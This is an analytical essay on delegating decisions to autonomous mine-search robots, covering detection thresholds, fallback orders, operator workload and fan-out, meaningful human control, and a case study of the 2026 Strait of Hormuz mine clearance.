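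An error of less than half a percentage point caused all this. The error could arise just from moving the robot from its test field to a lane where mines are ten times as common, even if its software interpreted images as well as before. It is also hard to rule out, because someone would have to inspect 1,497 low-scoring objects and find no threats to show with 95% confidence that under 0.2% of such objects are threats.

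Field trials give little reason to trust a detector's raw scores. Kafkasyali, Toader and colleagues (2026) report in *SAFARI* that their robot's detector scored even some clearly visible, well-lit objects below 0.6. They set the threshold for accepting a detection at 0.12. Scores varied greatly between classes and were particularly unreliable for classes that were probably rare in the training data.

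An unfamiliar object is harder still to assess, because a score for how unusual it looks isn't a probability that it is dangerous. The officer could instead estimate that probability from local records of objects that earlier robots failed to identify. If one in 100 of those was a threat, the estimated risk would be 1%, five times the 0.2% threshold, and the grey box should go to a person.

### What the robot can do while it waits

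After the robot has referred the grey box, it still has to do something. Each response is safe in some places and dangerous in others.

| Response | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | The robot is at a safe distance and can wait | It blocks a lane while a convoy stands under fire |
| Mark the spot | People who come later know what the mark means | The mark disappears, or people take unmarked ground to be safe |
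| Withdraw | The robot has checked the ground behind it | Conditions behind it have changed, or nobody then watches the object |
| Look again from another angle | The first view was poor | The new position is on unsearched ground or too close |
| Continue elsewhere | The report shows the gap in the search | The report leaves out the gap, or the route runs past the object |
| Ask | A person has a good picture and time to study it | No reply comes, or the person approves the software's guess without looking |

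The robot might be able to identify the object without a person's help by looking again. Kafkasyali and colleagues point out that a suspicious object must then both attract and repel the robot, because a closer view helps but getting close is risky. They tested this with a four-legged robot in 11 missions at three outdoor sites, looking for things such as litter, hazard plates and bags, not explosives.

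For each patch of ground, the software adds up evidence for and against a hazard. It limits the total so that many similar views don't create false certainty. It counts seeing nothing as evidence against a hazard only where an object of an assumed size would have been visible. The resulting map separates ground with signs of a hazard from ground that the robot observed well enough without finding any, and marks the rest as inconclusive. This is more useful to an officer than leaving it blank.

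The assumed size greatly affected how many objects the robot found. On a road with eight planted objects, it found all eight when it assumed a radius of 0.2 metres. When it assumed 1.2 metres, it finished 23% sooner but found only four. Reported coverage exceeded 99.9% in both runs. The robot also looked only for things on a list of written descriptions, so it might have ignored a grey box missing from the list, however many times it passed. Changing the list took about 30 minutes.

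### If no answer comes

A robot in a tunnel that gets no reply can't tell whether its question never reached the surface, the operator is still thinking, or the reply got lost on the way back. If the order doesn't cover this situation, the robot will follow a programmer's default setting, which the officer may not know.

*Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop with six British regulatory and assurance bodies. Participants wanted the documented safety argument for an inspection robot to cover its fallback modes as well as normal operation, and to specify in advance how it handles failures without human help. In one of the workshop's examples, underwater robots that inspect pier poles surface by themselves if they develop a fault or their batteries run low. That makes sense at a pier, but surfacing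 could reveal a vessel searching for mines near an enemy.

For the truck lane, the order might be for the robot to wait ten minutes, mark the box and return along its own track. The robot should then report the lane as unsearched from the box onward, and should never treat silence as permission to drive past or to place a charge. In a collapsed building, the better instruction may be to record the unexplained object and keep searching the other rooms, since a survivor may be in one of them.

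The order should also cover late replies. A "go ahead" based on a picture taken 20 minutes ago may be dangerous now, so each reply should state which object it refers to and expire after a set time. The people waiting for the robot also need a deadline, after which they treat the lane as closed.

### A safety controller for a nuclear inspection robot

Engineers can put such instructions into a small controller that overrides the rest of the software, and can then check the controller mathematically. Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, do this for an illustrative robot that patrols four points in a nuclear store and measures the radiation at each. The controller has three modes:

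- Patrol: the robot follows its route at full speed and accepts commands from an operator.
- Caution: if radiation passes a first limit, the robot slows down, continues along its route and ignores the operator.
- Emergency retrieval: if radiation passes a second, higher limit, the robot stops where it is, ignores the operator and waits for someone to fetch it.

If the battery runs too low in any mode, the mission ends.

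Formal verification checks every situation that a mathematical model can reach, whereas an ordinary test tries only some of the situations that could arise. Here it showed that the controller can never get stuck and that the same events always lead to the same behaviour. The team also wrote checks to confirm that each radiation reading leads to the right speed, that operators can't take over in the two higher modes, and that the robot never leaves emergency mode during a mission.

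A second model adds an assumed 1% chance of entering a forbidden zone on each move, which comes to about 4% over four moves. If the true chance were 5% per move, the total would be about 19%, and the 4% figure would badly understate the danger even though the arithmetic was correct.

Both models take the radiation readings as given, so they can't show that the sensor is accurate. The probabilistic model leaves out the radio link that the robot is supposed to use to send its readings to a remote station. Nobody fetches the robot in that model either, so a robot that stops with enough charge stays there forever. In a real store, somebody might have to enter an area of critical radiation to get it. The paper's discussion of regulation describes the emergency mode as "immediate withdrawal", but the robot in the models halts in place, so an officer who read only that passage would wrongly expect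 it to come back.

Whether the robot should ignore its operator is also debatable. Doing so prevents a hasty command from sending it further into danger, but it also means that an operator who knows the sensor is faulty can't move the robot. The regulators' workshop, which some of the same researchers ran, asked for guarantees that operators can intervene when needed. A narrower rule might meet both aims. For example, the robot could refuse commands to go forward but accept a command to return.

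A similar controller could slow or stop the lane robot when it meets something unfamiliar. Verification could then prove that the robot stops whenever its unfamiliarity score exceeds a limit, but not that the grey box would score that high. This problem is easier for the nuclear robot because its sensor measures the hazard itself.

### Opponents who deceive sensors

The grey box was unfamiliar by accident, but an opponent may deliberately use objects that the software misidentifies. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) notes that deliberately altered images can receive high confidence scores even when they belong to no known class, and describes a method that rejected many of them. Lekhak and colleagues warn that Monte Carlo dropout may not work against every kind of attack.

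Deception also undermines calibration, because a calibrated score is based on how often similar objects were dangerous in the past. If an opponent learns what the robot ignores, threats will become more common among low-scoring objects even though the software hasn't changed. An opponent can also leave odd but harmless objects to waste the inspectors' time. If the officer raises the threshold to cope with these, the robot will miss more real threats.

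Random inspection offers some protection. In the earlier example, people would inspect 80 of the 8,000 objects that the robot would leave under the rule. They would have a 96% chance of finding no threats if 0.05% of those objects are threats, but a 98% chance of finding at least one if an opponent has raised the share to 5%. Finding even one threat among the 80 would be a good reason to stop trusting the scores and search that ground again with a different type of sensor.

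## How much can one commander oversee?

When a robot refers an unidentified object to a person, that person may have several other robots to watch. In the truck lane, that person would probably be an operator working for the engineer officer. To oversee a robot properly, the operator has to know which ground it has examined, so the screen should show both the planned route and the track it actually drove. The operator also has to understand what the robot's confidence means, since "98% tin can" may come from a program that has never seen a similar object. The operator needs enough time to study the picture, and commands to stop or turn back have to reach the robot and work.

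An operator can lack some of this without noticing. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a report on drone swarms in disaster response, points out that software has already filtered, merged and ranked what operators see. If it leaves low-scoring objects off the map, the ground looks clear and the operator has no reason to ask about it. Longo also describes how demands for oversight become on-screen prompts, so that operators keep formal responsibility but may lose the practical means to interrupt or disagree. For example, an operator who presses "confirm" 40 times an hour may follow the procedure but oversee very little.

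### The simple estimate

Robotics researchers call the number of robots one person can handle the "fan-out". Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023), in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, give a formula that amounts to

number of robots = (time a robot runs unattended ÷ time each intervention takes) + 1

A robot's unattended time is how long it can run before its performance falls below an acceptable minimum. Suppose each lane robot runs for ten minutes before it needs help, and each intervention takes two minutes. While one robot runs, the operator can attend to five others and then return to it, so the estimate is that one operator can oversee six robots.

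With six robots, the operator is busy every minute and never has time to check on a robot that hasn't asked for help. With four, the operator is busy for eight minutes out of every twelve. Some slack is necessary because robots don't need help at regular intervals. If all six stop at the same moment, the last one waits ten minutes before the operator opens its picture. If it has orders to turn back after ten minutes without a reply, it will leave just as the operator gets to it.

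A longer burst is worse. Suppose the six robots reach ground littered with scrap, and each finds something it can't identify after every two minutes of searching. The formula's limit falls from six robots to two. The operator can settle only one case every two minutes, so in each twelve-minute cycle a robot searches for two minutes, has the operator's attention for two and waits for eight. The six robots cover no more ground than two would. For none of the six to wait, the operator would have to judge each object in 24 seconds.

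Robots that search the same area with the same software tend to meet the same difficulty together, so their referrals to the commander are likely to come in bursts. Six referrals are easy to handle when spread over an hour but not when they arrive within two minutes, and the hourly average is the same in both cases.

A sudden increase in the number of robots may also affect how well a person monitors them. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours. One drone vanished in each clip, and participants had to name its colour. They were less accurate when the number of drones rose by eight from one clip to the next than when it stayed the same. Steps of two made little difference to accuracy, and some participants said large increases caused panic or stress. Spotting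 a missing dot is much simpler than judging a possible mine, and the participants were online volunteers, so the result supports adding robots gradually but doesn't show how many one person can safely oversee.

### What happened when people supervised several drones

*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared the estimate with what pilots knew about their drones. Six experienced pilots wore headsets that showed a miniature 3D city, and supervised 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones as they inspected buildings. The researchers paused each seven-minute session three times, hid the display and asked questions such as how many drones had stopped and why.

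From earlier trials, the team estimated that a drone needed attention about every 263 seconds and that an intervention took 24.81 seconds on average. Dividing 263 by 24.81 gives an estimate of 10.6 drones per commander. The team left out the "plus one", which seems right because the 263 seconds run from the start of one intervention to the start of the next, so they already include the intervention.

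| Drones | Awareness of the drones' status (0 to 1) | Awareness of the mission's progress (0 to 1) | Points inspected per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 39.6 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 38.2 |
| 15 | 0.61 | 0.70 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of their drones had already dropped at ten, although the formula suggested that ten was manageable. The mission results barely showed this drop. Ten drones inspected nearly twice as many points as five, and a commander who looked only at coverage would have chosen 15. The drop from 38 points per drone to 32 isn't clear evidence of overload, because there were only 532 points in total, too few for 15 drones to inspect 38 different points each.

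Xu and colleagues treat 10.6 drones as an upper bound and five to ten as the practical range. One pilot said five would be comfortable and ten "pushing it". The study involved only six pilots and a routine inspection task, so even this range is tentative for a search, where drones may find things nobody planned for.

A search-and-rescue experiment came closer to the problem of referral. In *Advising Agent for Supporting Human-Multi-Drone Team Collaboration*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2025) had each participant supervise six simulated drones looking for people in a town. The 40 participants, mostly technology workers or computer science students, were in two groups. In the second group, each person flew 20-minute missions both with and without a program that recommended what to do next. With the advice, they found 20% more targets and searched 26.2% more of the area. Their reported workload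 hardly changed, at 57.5 with the advice and 58.9 without.

The program seems to have helped partly by prompting people to adjust the drones' search settings or the difficulty rating of an area, which they otherwise neglected. They did this 6.75 times on average with the advice and 2.25 times without it. Participants thought they could manage 7.5 drones with the program and 6.8 without it, but nobody tested this by giving them more drones. In an early version, the advice appeared in a separate tab, and operators who felt pressed to answer the drones' alerts often missed it.

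How this system handles a busy operator matters for the capacity estimate. If a drone is highly confident that it has found a person, it stops and waits for a reply. If it is less confident, it looks more closely and sends an alert that expires. If the closer look doesn't raise its confidence enough, the drone dismisses the object by itself. This keeps the drones moving, but when the operator is overloaded, they will also dismiss some objects that no human has seen, and one of those could be a survivor half hidden by a wall.

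Older results vary too much for one number to fit every task. *Plan or not* (2014) gives a fan-out of 1.66 for robots in an urban search-and-rescue task, and 2.30 when the robots could plan. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that in an earlier study by Olsen and Wood, the benefit of adding simulated search robots levelled off at about eight. Taranta and colleagues report that one user controlled 174 vehicles, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground, in a November 2021 field experiment for the US defence research agency DARPA.

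That user gave high-level commands to the swarm, so the work did not grow much with each extra vehicle. Judging what the vehicles find would take more work as their number grew. If each of 174 search robots referred one object an hour, and a person needed two minutes to judge each object, the referrals would take 348 minutes of human attention every hour. That would occupy about six people full time, though one person might be able to send out all the robots.

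### Trusting a report too much or too little

Hepworth and colleagues describe over-trust as overconfidence in a machine, which may lead operators to miss its errors. Under-trust means that operators don't use all of the machine's abilities and often end up with more work.

Over-trust and under-trust both distort the capacity estimate. An operator who approves every suggestion in ten seconds could, by the formula, handle 61 of the lane robots, because the formula includes the length of an intervention but not its quality. If another operator doubts the robots and at every intervention also inspects two objects they had labelled harmless, each intervention takes six minutes and the estimate falls to two robots. Whether this is under-trust or good sense depends on how often the labels are wrong.

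Whether people trust a machine is easier to measure than whether they should. In *A Systems Engineering Framework for Vision-Language-Enabled UAV Triage and Disaster Response* (2026), participants in a simulated drone triage task reported less workload with an AI assistant and rated it highly for trust. People might give the same ratings to an assistant that was confidently wrong. The participants in Barr and colleagues' experiment mostly followed the advice and did better for it, so their trust seems to have been justified on average, but that doesn't show whether they would have noticed bad advice.

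The opposite problem is that a robot may depend on people who give it wrong answers. *HARPS* (2021) describes a search in which a robot asked its human partner questions. Some users struggled to notice questions and answer them promptly, and accurate answers helped more than frequent ones. One user who was available for 31% of the questions caught the target in 188 seconds, while another who was available for 80% caught it in 168.

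Hepworth and colleagues cite a 2011 review which found that a robot's performance and attributes influence people's trust in it more than any other factor. This could mislead people who supervise a search, because they see only part of that performance. They notice every false alarm, which wastes their time, but don't learn of a missed mine until somebody hits it. Operators may therefore trust a careless robot more than a cautious one. Researchers could test this by mixing known errors into a robot's reports and counting how often operators accept wrong reports and reject correct ones.

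### Meaningful human control or meaningful human command?

If one person can properly watch only a handful of machines, an army that wants to use dozens has to employ more operators or accept less supervision. This is partly why the dispute over meaningful human control matters here. As Hepworth and colleagues use the term, the person needn't steer, but must have enough insight and time to make a real decision about stepping in. Drawing on work by Ekelhof and Eklund, they list four elements that most definitions share:

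- Operators have the training and the information to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene effectively, with enough time to do so.
- Testing has shown that the system is predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at every stage, from design to retirement.

A search robot in a tunnel could satisfy three of these without a radio link, so the dispute is mostly about intervention. The UN's expert group on autonomous weapons has moved to the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which leaves more room for such cases.

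The rival idea is "meaningful human command", a term Devitt introduced in 2023. Devitt proposed that commanders approve well-bounded actions in advance, much as patients set out their treatment choices in advance care directives. Hepworth and colleagues instead base their version on mission command, so the machine works from the commander's intent, a short statement of the operation's purpose, method and desired end state. They revise Bunker's 2020 assessment of which mission command principles apply to machines.

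| Principle | Bunker, 2020 | Revised view, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, in the sense of working confidence |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set limits |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |

Mutual trust between a commander and a robot isn't possible because the robot can't trust the commander. Hepworth and colleagues think the commander's confidence in the robot may be enough if the robot is reliable and people keep overseeing it.

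The other verdicts are more optimistic than the evidence allows. Four of them change from "partly" to some kind of "yes", largely because of a fictional story about a robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The story can illustrate what the principles would mean for a machine, but it can't show that any machine can follow them. Hepworth and colleagues acknowledge that the machine's side of shared understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined" in existing research.

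The story also shows how initiative can go wrong. The commander tells the vehicle to report with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it wasn't delivered, and takes the detour anyway. The commander approves the detour when the vehicle is already partway through it. The order didn't say whether the vehicle could proceed without an answer. Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working well, and for a patient who needs surgery it may have been the best choice. In a minefield, though, proceeding without an answer could take the robot, and later the trucks, onto unsearched ground.

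Command remains the more realistic model beyond radio range, but it still requires people who can judge what the robot brings back. Where there is a link and enough time, giving up the ability to intervene gains little.

### Can a machine accept a risk for other people?

The story doesn't support the table's "yes" for risk acceptance. The vehicle calculates the risks of three routes, and the commander chooses one. That is a good division of work, but it is the commander who accepts the risk.

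A supporter of the table could reply that human subordinates accept risks all the time. A sergeant with orders to keep casualties low decides alone whether to cross a street, and a robot with a numerical limit might decide more consistently than a tired sergeant. That is a fair point about consistency, but the sergeant can object to the order, can learn that the people across the street are not who the order assumed, and will have to explain the decision to them or their families. A robot that compares 2.5% with a limit of 3% does none of this and only carries out a decision somebody made when setting the limit.

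That person may not realise how much risk the limit allows. Suppose the engineer officer lets robots open any lane where the estimated chance of a remaining mine is below 3%, and by evening they have opened 20 lanes at just under that figure. If the lanes are independent, the chance that at least one holds a mine is about 46%. The officer might well have refused that combined risk, even though every robot stayed within its limit. The officer therefore needs a limit on it for the whole operation, and has to check the total before more trucks set out.

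The risk also falls on people who had no say in it. The soldier in the story is unconscious, and the truck drivers will probably never see the robot's report. Somebody with authority over them has to decide whether the purpose is worth the danger. The machine can supply the risk figure and turn back when that figure is too high.

### What belongs in the order

A sound delegation order settles these matters before the robot leaves. For the truck lane it might read as follows.

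| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether 12 supply trucks can use this lane tonight. "No" is an acceptable answer. |
| Area | From the junction to the ford, four metres wide. Other ground counts as unsearched. |
| Time limit | Report by 18:00. The report expires at midnight, or sooner if anyone sees enemy activity near the lane. |
| Permitted actions | Drive, scan, mark and return along the same track. Do not place charges or leave the lane. |
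| Confidence required | Less than a 3% chance that a mine remains, with the assumptions behind the figure. |
| Referral | Send every unidentified object to the named operator, who has at most four robots. If no reply comes within ten minutes, mark the object and return. If more than two cases are waiting, a second operator takes over two of the robots. |
| Residual risk | The engineer officer, by name, accepts or refuses it before the first truck enters. A named deputy does so if the officer is unavailable. |

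The robot should repeat the order back before it sets off, as the vehicle in the story does. A wrong coordinate is much easier to spot on a map at this point than after the search.

The required confidence has to be achievable. In the earlier example, two clear passes left a risk of 2.5%, so the robot can meet a limit of 3%. It could not meet a limit of 2% with that sensor alone, because the risk never falls below 2.1%. With a 2% limit and no deadline, the robot would search until its battery ran down.

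The order should name the officer who accepts the risk from the start. If nobody decides who that is until the trucks are waiting, the decision may fall to whoever is nearest the screen, likely the operator, who may have no authority over the drivers and has just spent the afternoon checking images of scrap metal.

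## What did the clearance of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026 show?

The Strait of Hormuz lies between Iran and Oman, and about a fifth of the world's oil passed through it before the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Iran mined the strait that spring. US forces used uncrewed craft to help find the mines, and on 27 August they declared the main shipping lanes clear. Like the engineer officer, shipowners then had to decide whether to rely on the search, but they couldn't see its results. Most of what outsiders know about the clearance comes from the warring governments or from unnamed sources.

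### The Navy replaces its minesweepers

In June 2025, after an Israeli attack, Iran loaded mines onto naval vessels but did not mine the strait, according to US officials cited in The Irish Times' *Iran abandoned plans to use maritime mines in blockade of Hormuz Strait* (2025). Brad Cooper was then the nominee to lead US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs US military operations in the Middle East. He told senators that the United States could handle the threat but that it would take "weeks and months, not days", according to Jewish Insider's *U.S. is prepared to counter potential closure of Strait of Hormuz* (2025).

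That same month, the Secretary of the Navy certified that the littoral combat ship, a light warship for coastal waters, could replace the region's Avenger-class minesweepers and MH-53E helicopters when equipped with uncrewed boats and helicopter-borne systems for hunting mines, according to the fiscal 2025 edition of *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* by DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office. Expeditionary teams, small units that can work without a large ship, were to supplement it.

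An Avenger has a wooden hull and can work inside a minefield. The new ships are aluminium, so they have to stay outside and send machines in. The Navy retired its four Avengers in Bahrain in 2025, and three of the new ships arrived in the region that year. In mid-March 2026, with mining reportedly under way, one of the three was in the Indian Ocean and the other two were in Singapore (Military Times, 2026).

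### What the test office could not judge

The Navy knew before the certification that the test data had gaps. The fiscal 2024 edition of DOT&E's *Littoral Combat Ship (LCS)* states that DOT&E could not determine how effective the package was because it had too little data on two helicopter systems. It recommends testing both in fiscal 2025, but the Navy ran no operational tests of the package that year. In the next report, dated 13 March 2026, DOT&E repeated that it could not determine the package's effectiveness and added that the Navy's programme office did not intend to run the remaining tests.

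The findings differ between components. In the table, the 2016 finding on neutralisation and the 29% figure come from older test reports that Military Times cites.

| Component | Task | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Towed sonar and uncrewed boat | Search the water and seabed | Declared ready for initial use in 2023; no adequate test of protection against cyber attack |
| Helicopter laser | Spot mines near the surface | Low reliability before the Navy fielded it; too little data since then |
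| Helicopter neutraliser | Destroy mines with remotely guided devices | As for the laser; in 2016 it could not neutralise most mines in the Navy's own threat scenarios |
| Uncrewed sweep boat | Set off mines with sound and magnetic fields | Not suitable for operations; available only 29% of the time in 2022 |

Missing data don't show that equipment fails, and the worst findings on the helicopter systems are ten years old. The Navy had given the office some data from the fleet's use of the systems, but the office found those insufficient too. A commander therefore could not have found a probability of detection for the laser in the office's reports.

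Admiral Daryl Caudle, the Navy's most senior officer, defended the equipment in Navy Times, calling it "a very, very good package" when it is "full up", meaning complete and working. That condition matters because the package's sweep boat had been available less than a third of the time. Caudle also listed other means of clearing mines, including the remaining minesweepers in Japan and help from allies, and said ships built for the purpose were the best solution.

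Retired minesweeper officers disagreed about the new systems. Mike Sparks, who had commanded one of the retired Avengers, told Military Times that he expected the technology to succeed, and recalled that people had doubted his ship too. Anthony Cowden worried that the package was unproven in combat. Ethan Connell, an analyst at George Mason University, said that in clear water off California the systems had reported both more and fewer mines than the testers had placed. He also said that each mission took nearly six hours to prepare.

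### From April to August

CENTCOM's *U.S. Forces Start Mine Clearance Mission in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) announced the operation on 11 April. According to the text, though, forces only "began setting conditions" for clearance. Two destroyers had passed through the strait, and underwater drones were to join them "in the coming days". Cooper, who by now commanded CENTCOM, promised merchant ships a new passage, separate from the old lanes.

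Reuters' *Mine threat in parts of Hormuz not fully understood* (2026) reports that on 17 April the Navy told mariners the mine threat in those lanes was "not fully understood" and that they should consider staying away. Business Standard's *US efforts to clear mines in Strait of Hormuz*, citing the Washington Post, reports that Pentagon officials still had not settled on a plan in late April. They were discussing helicopters, drones and divers, and dedicated mine-hunting ships were on their way from Japan.

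In June it became less certain who should clear the mines. The United States and Iran reached an interim deal under which Iran was to remove them, while Britain and France planned their own multinational mission. Fighting resumed in July, and on 8 July the head of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, said that mines still kept ships from using the lanes. There were few public reports of progress until late August, when President Trump and then Cooper announced that the work was done.

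### Who searched and who destroyed the mines?

Cooper credited Navy divers, Navy SEALs (special forces) and aircraft from four services, but did not mention uncrewed boats in the remarks journalists quoted. The main account of their role is a Financial Times report based on people familiar with the mission, summarised in *How US used Navy divers, underwater drones to clear Strait of Hormuz* (Stephen N R, 2026). In that account, uncrewed boats and underwater vehicles searched the seabed with high-resolution sonar. When they found a suspected mine, divers could go out in an inflatable boat, swim to it, attach a charge and detonate it from a distance. Robotic underwater craft could also destroy mines, but the summary doesn't specify how often they did.

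According to The Insider's Russian summary of the same report, *США за четыре месяца тайно разминировали Ормузский пролив*, the divers did most of the work, so people still had to enter the minefield. No US casualties are known.

CENTCOM has confirmed some use of underwater drones. In September one malfunctioned and Iran captured it. A spokesman said the drone had been "surveying regional waters in support of ongoing operations" and described it as an older model without sensitive data, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*. He didn't say whether the operators had received the survey data before they lost the drone. If they hadn't, someone had to search the area again.

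It is less clear whether the ships the Navy certified in 2025 played much part. Newsit's Greek summary of the *Financial Times* report mentions tracking data that placed the usual mine-hunting ships outside the Gulf from early June. It also names a type of uncrewed boat that can tow sonar, as the boat in the certified package does. Most plausibly, expeditionary teams did much of the clearance, perhaps with some of the package's equipment. If so, the clearance would support the part of the certification that relied on these teams. It would provide little evidence about the two helicopter systems the test office couldn't judge, unless they were part of the "air power" Cooper mentioned, which could equally mean strikes on minelayers.

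### How many mines were there?

Published estimates of the number of mines range from about a dozen to about 80. The lowest comes from unnamed sources quoted in Deccan Herald's *Strait of Hormuz mines*. The highest is the IMO's, reported by Wittels, Smith and Longley (2026) in *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz’s Shipping Lanes*. Kurdistan24's *Clearing Iranian Mines From Strait of Hormuz Could Take Six Months* reports a third figure from a classified briefing to members of Congress. The Pentagon called the leaked information inaccurate but did not correct it.

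| Date in 2026 | Estimate | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| March | About a dozen mines, recently laid | Sources who spoke to Reuters |
| 21 April | 20 or more in and around the strait | Three officials who described the briefing |
| 26 June | About 80 in the historic lanes | IMO |
| 26 August | "No one except Iran knows the locations" | Iran's deputy foreign minister |
| 27 August | None left in the lanes; no number removed | CENTCOM |

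These figures may be consistent, since Iran could have laid more mines between March and June, but none comes with a published method or a margin of error. The sources also disagree on when the mining began. *Navy has cleared mines from the Strait of Hormuz, CENTCOM says* (Slayton, 2026) puts it in early April, while others put it in March. At one point, an Iranian deputy foreign minister denied that Iran was laying any mines.

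The number of mines matters when judging the result. If a clearance has a 99% chance of removing each mine, independently of the others, there is an 11% chance that at least one of a dozen mines remains. With 80 mines, the chance is 55%.

Physical evidence of mines was scarce throughout. The Financial Times report mentions only one confirmed sighting, by a Pakistani survey vessel in May. Wittels and colleagues describe a Pakistani report of a mine near Oman in mid-June, on a route that the US Navy had called free of mines. It isn't clear whether this was the object sighted in May. Oman warned on 30 May of a floating object that might be a mine, but did not confirm that it was one, according to gCaptain's *Oman Warns of Suspected Floating Mine in Hormuz Reinforcing Shipping Industry Fears*.

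Analysts told the Financial Times that satellite images offered no clear evidence for some of Iran's claims. This is a reason to doubt Iran's statements, particularly as Iran gains from exaggerating, but it's weaker evidence about the mines themselves, because a satellite can photograph a boat at work but not a mine on the seabed. Iran's claim to know every mine's location is also doubtful, because US officials told the New York Times in April that Iran couldn't find all of its own mines. If the officials were right, the searchers would have had an incomplete list even with Iran's full cooperation.

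### What did "clear" cover?

On 25 August Trump wrote that the Navy had removed or detonated all mines in the strait's international waters. Schuler (2026), in *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran’s Mines From Strait of Hormuz*, points out that Cooper's claim two days later was narrower. It covered the Traffic Separation Scheme, the established pair of lanes that separates ships sailing in opposite directions.

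On the same day, however, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships, warned of drifting or uncharted mines in and near those lanes, kept the official danger areas in force and left its threat level at "severe". It also said that surveying and clearance were continuing across the strait. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *تقرير*, an Arabic summary of the Financial Times report, the US Navy runs JMIC, so captains were getting different messages from closely related sources.

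JMIC's warning was more useful to a captain than Cooper's report of finished work, because it described the remaining risk, though without a probability. A drifting mine can also enter a lane that has been completely cleared, and searching the seabed would not prevent that.

Shipowners and security advisers told the Financial Times that they were confident about the southern part of the strait near Oman, through which US forces had been directing ships, but less sure about the rest. They therefore trusted that southern part more than the stretch Cooper had just declared clear.

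By late August nearly 1,500 ships had passed through with US help, and no authority had confirmed a mine strike. If each passage had carried a 0.2% chance of a strike, at least one strike would have been 95% likely by then. The risk on the routes those ships took was therefore probably below 0.2% per passage. But the calculation doesn't cover water the ships avoided, and some mines detonate only after several ships have passed.

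### Forecast and result

In April, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, presented a wargame which suggested that a mostly uncrewed force could clear the strait within a few weeks. According to Dee (2026), in *UDT 2026*, the wargame assumed two possible minefields, each 40 by 100 kilometres, which would take 280 sonar runs of about ten hours each. Clark's possible force had 14 underwater vehicles and seven boats with towed sonar. If they shared the runs equally, each vehicle or boat would scan for about 133 hours, or less than six days nonstop. The remaining time would presumably go on maintenance, reviewing the recordings and dealing with what they showed.

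The actual operation took 138 days, or nearly 20 weeks, from the first announcement to the declaration. It also covered only the lanes, which are probably much smaller than the wargame's 8,000 square kilometres. But the forecast applied only if Iran didn't seriously oppose the machines, and small teams had to work mostly at night, within reach of Iranian missiles. Nobody has published how many vehicles took part or when they began searching in earnest, so we can't tell how much of the delay came from Iranian opposition, a late start or poor equipment.

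The congressional briefing's estimate for fully clearing the strait was up to six months, with work unlikely to start until the war ended. US forces finished the lanes sooner and under worse conditions, but they don't claim to have cleared the whole strait. Cooper's 2025 forecast of "weeks and months" has held up best, although it was so loose that it was unlikely to be wrong.

### What kept ships away?

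In March an analyst at RUSI, a British defence institute, argued that it takes only a few mines "to keep insurers nervous" (RUSI, *Three merchant ships struck as tensions rise in Hormuz strait*, 2026). By September insurance for a passage could cost up to ten times the prewar price, or about 10 million dollars for a typical supertanker. Such a ship carries roughly two million barrels, so the premium could add about five dollars to the cost of each barrel. Insurers price the danger from mines, missiles and drones together, and the published figures don't show how much of the premium was for mines.

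Events in early summer separate the danger of mines from the danger of attack more clearly. In the IMO's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), the secretary-general describes an evacuation of ships stuck in the Gulf. The ships took two alternative routes because mines had made the normal lanes unusable. After 136 ships with 2,900 seafarers had left, the organisers paused the evacuation because a ship had come under attack on the Omani route and they could no longer assure the ships' safety.

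Exports followed a similar pattern, and even a fragile peace seems to have done more for shipping than clear lanes did. In the last week of June, just after the interim deal, exports had recovered to about 80% of prewar levels, although the IMO still counted about 80 mines in the old lanes. In late August, after the declaration, traffic was very low. The strait had averaged 138 transits a day in 2025, but US forces assisted only 37 over two days that week. The National's *Centcom chief says Strait of Hormuz shipping lanes cleared of Iranian mines* (2026) reports ten commodity vessels on the eve of Cooper's statement, below the recent average of 15.

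Missiles and drones also account for nearly all the confirmed damage. Security consultants estimated in September that such attacks hit or targeted about one ship in 30. CENTCOM later said that over 95% of ships had sailed safely, according to Gulf News' *US commander reveals what he saw — and did not see — in Hormuz*. The two figures are compatible, and both may still worry shipowners. Shafaq News' *CENTCOM* (2026) reports that the Washington Institute, a think tank, counted 28 confirmed and reported attacks in October, the worst month since the institute's records began in 2017.

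Figures for traffic through the strait in the autumn differ sharply. International Business Times Australia's *Strait of Hormuz Still Choked as US Destroys Iranian Mine-Laying Drone* cites a tracking site's count of 5.4 transits a day in late November, about 6% of normal. CENTCOM's total of assisted ships rose from over 3,000 in late October to over 4,000 a month later, or very roughly 30 a day. The tracking site counts only ships that broadcast their position. Many ships under US protection may be sailing with transmitters off, which would explain much of the gap.

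### New mines after the declaration

Three days after the declaration, US forces struck launchers on Iran's Larak Island. CENTCOM said Iran had loaded them with rockets carrying sea mines (Hürriyet Daily News, *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*). A rocket could put a new mine into a lane within minutes, with no boat to intercept.

Iran then tried using uncrewed boats to lay mines. CENTCOM says its aircraft destroyed one on 29 November before it had laid any, and a second on 3 December. After each strike, CENTCOM repeated that the main lanes remained clear. By then, both sides were using machines for the dangerous part of laying and looking for mines.

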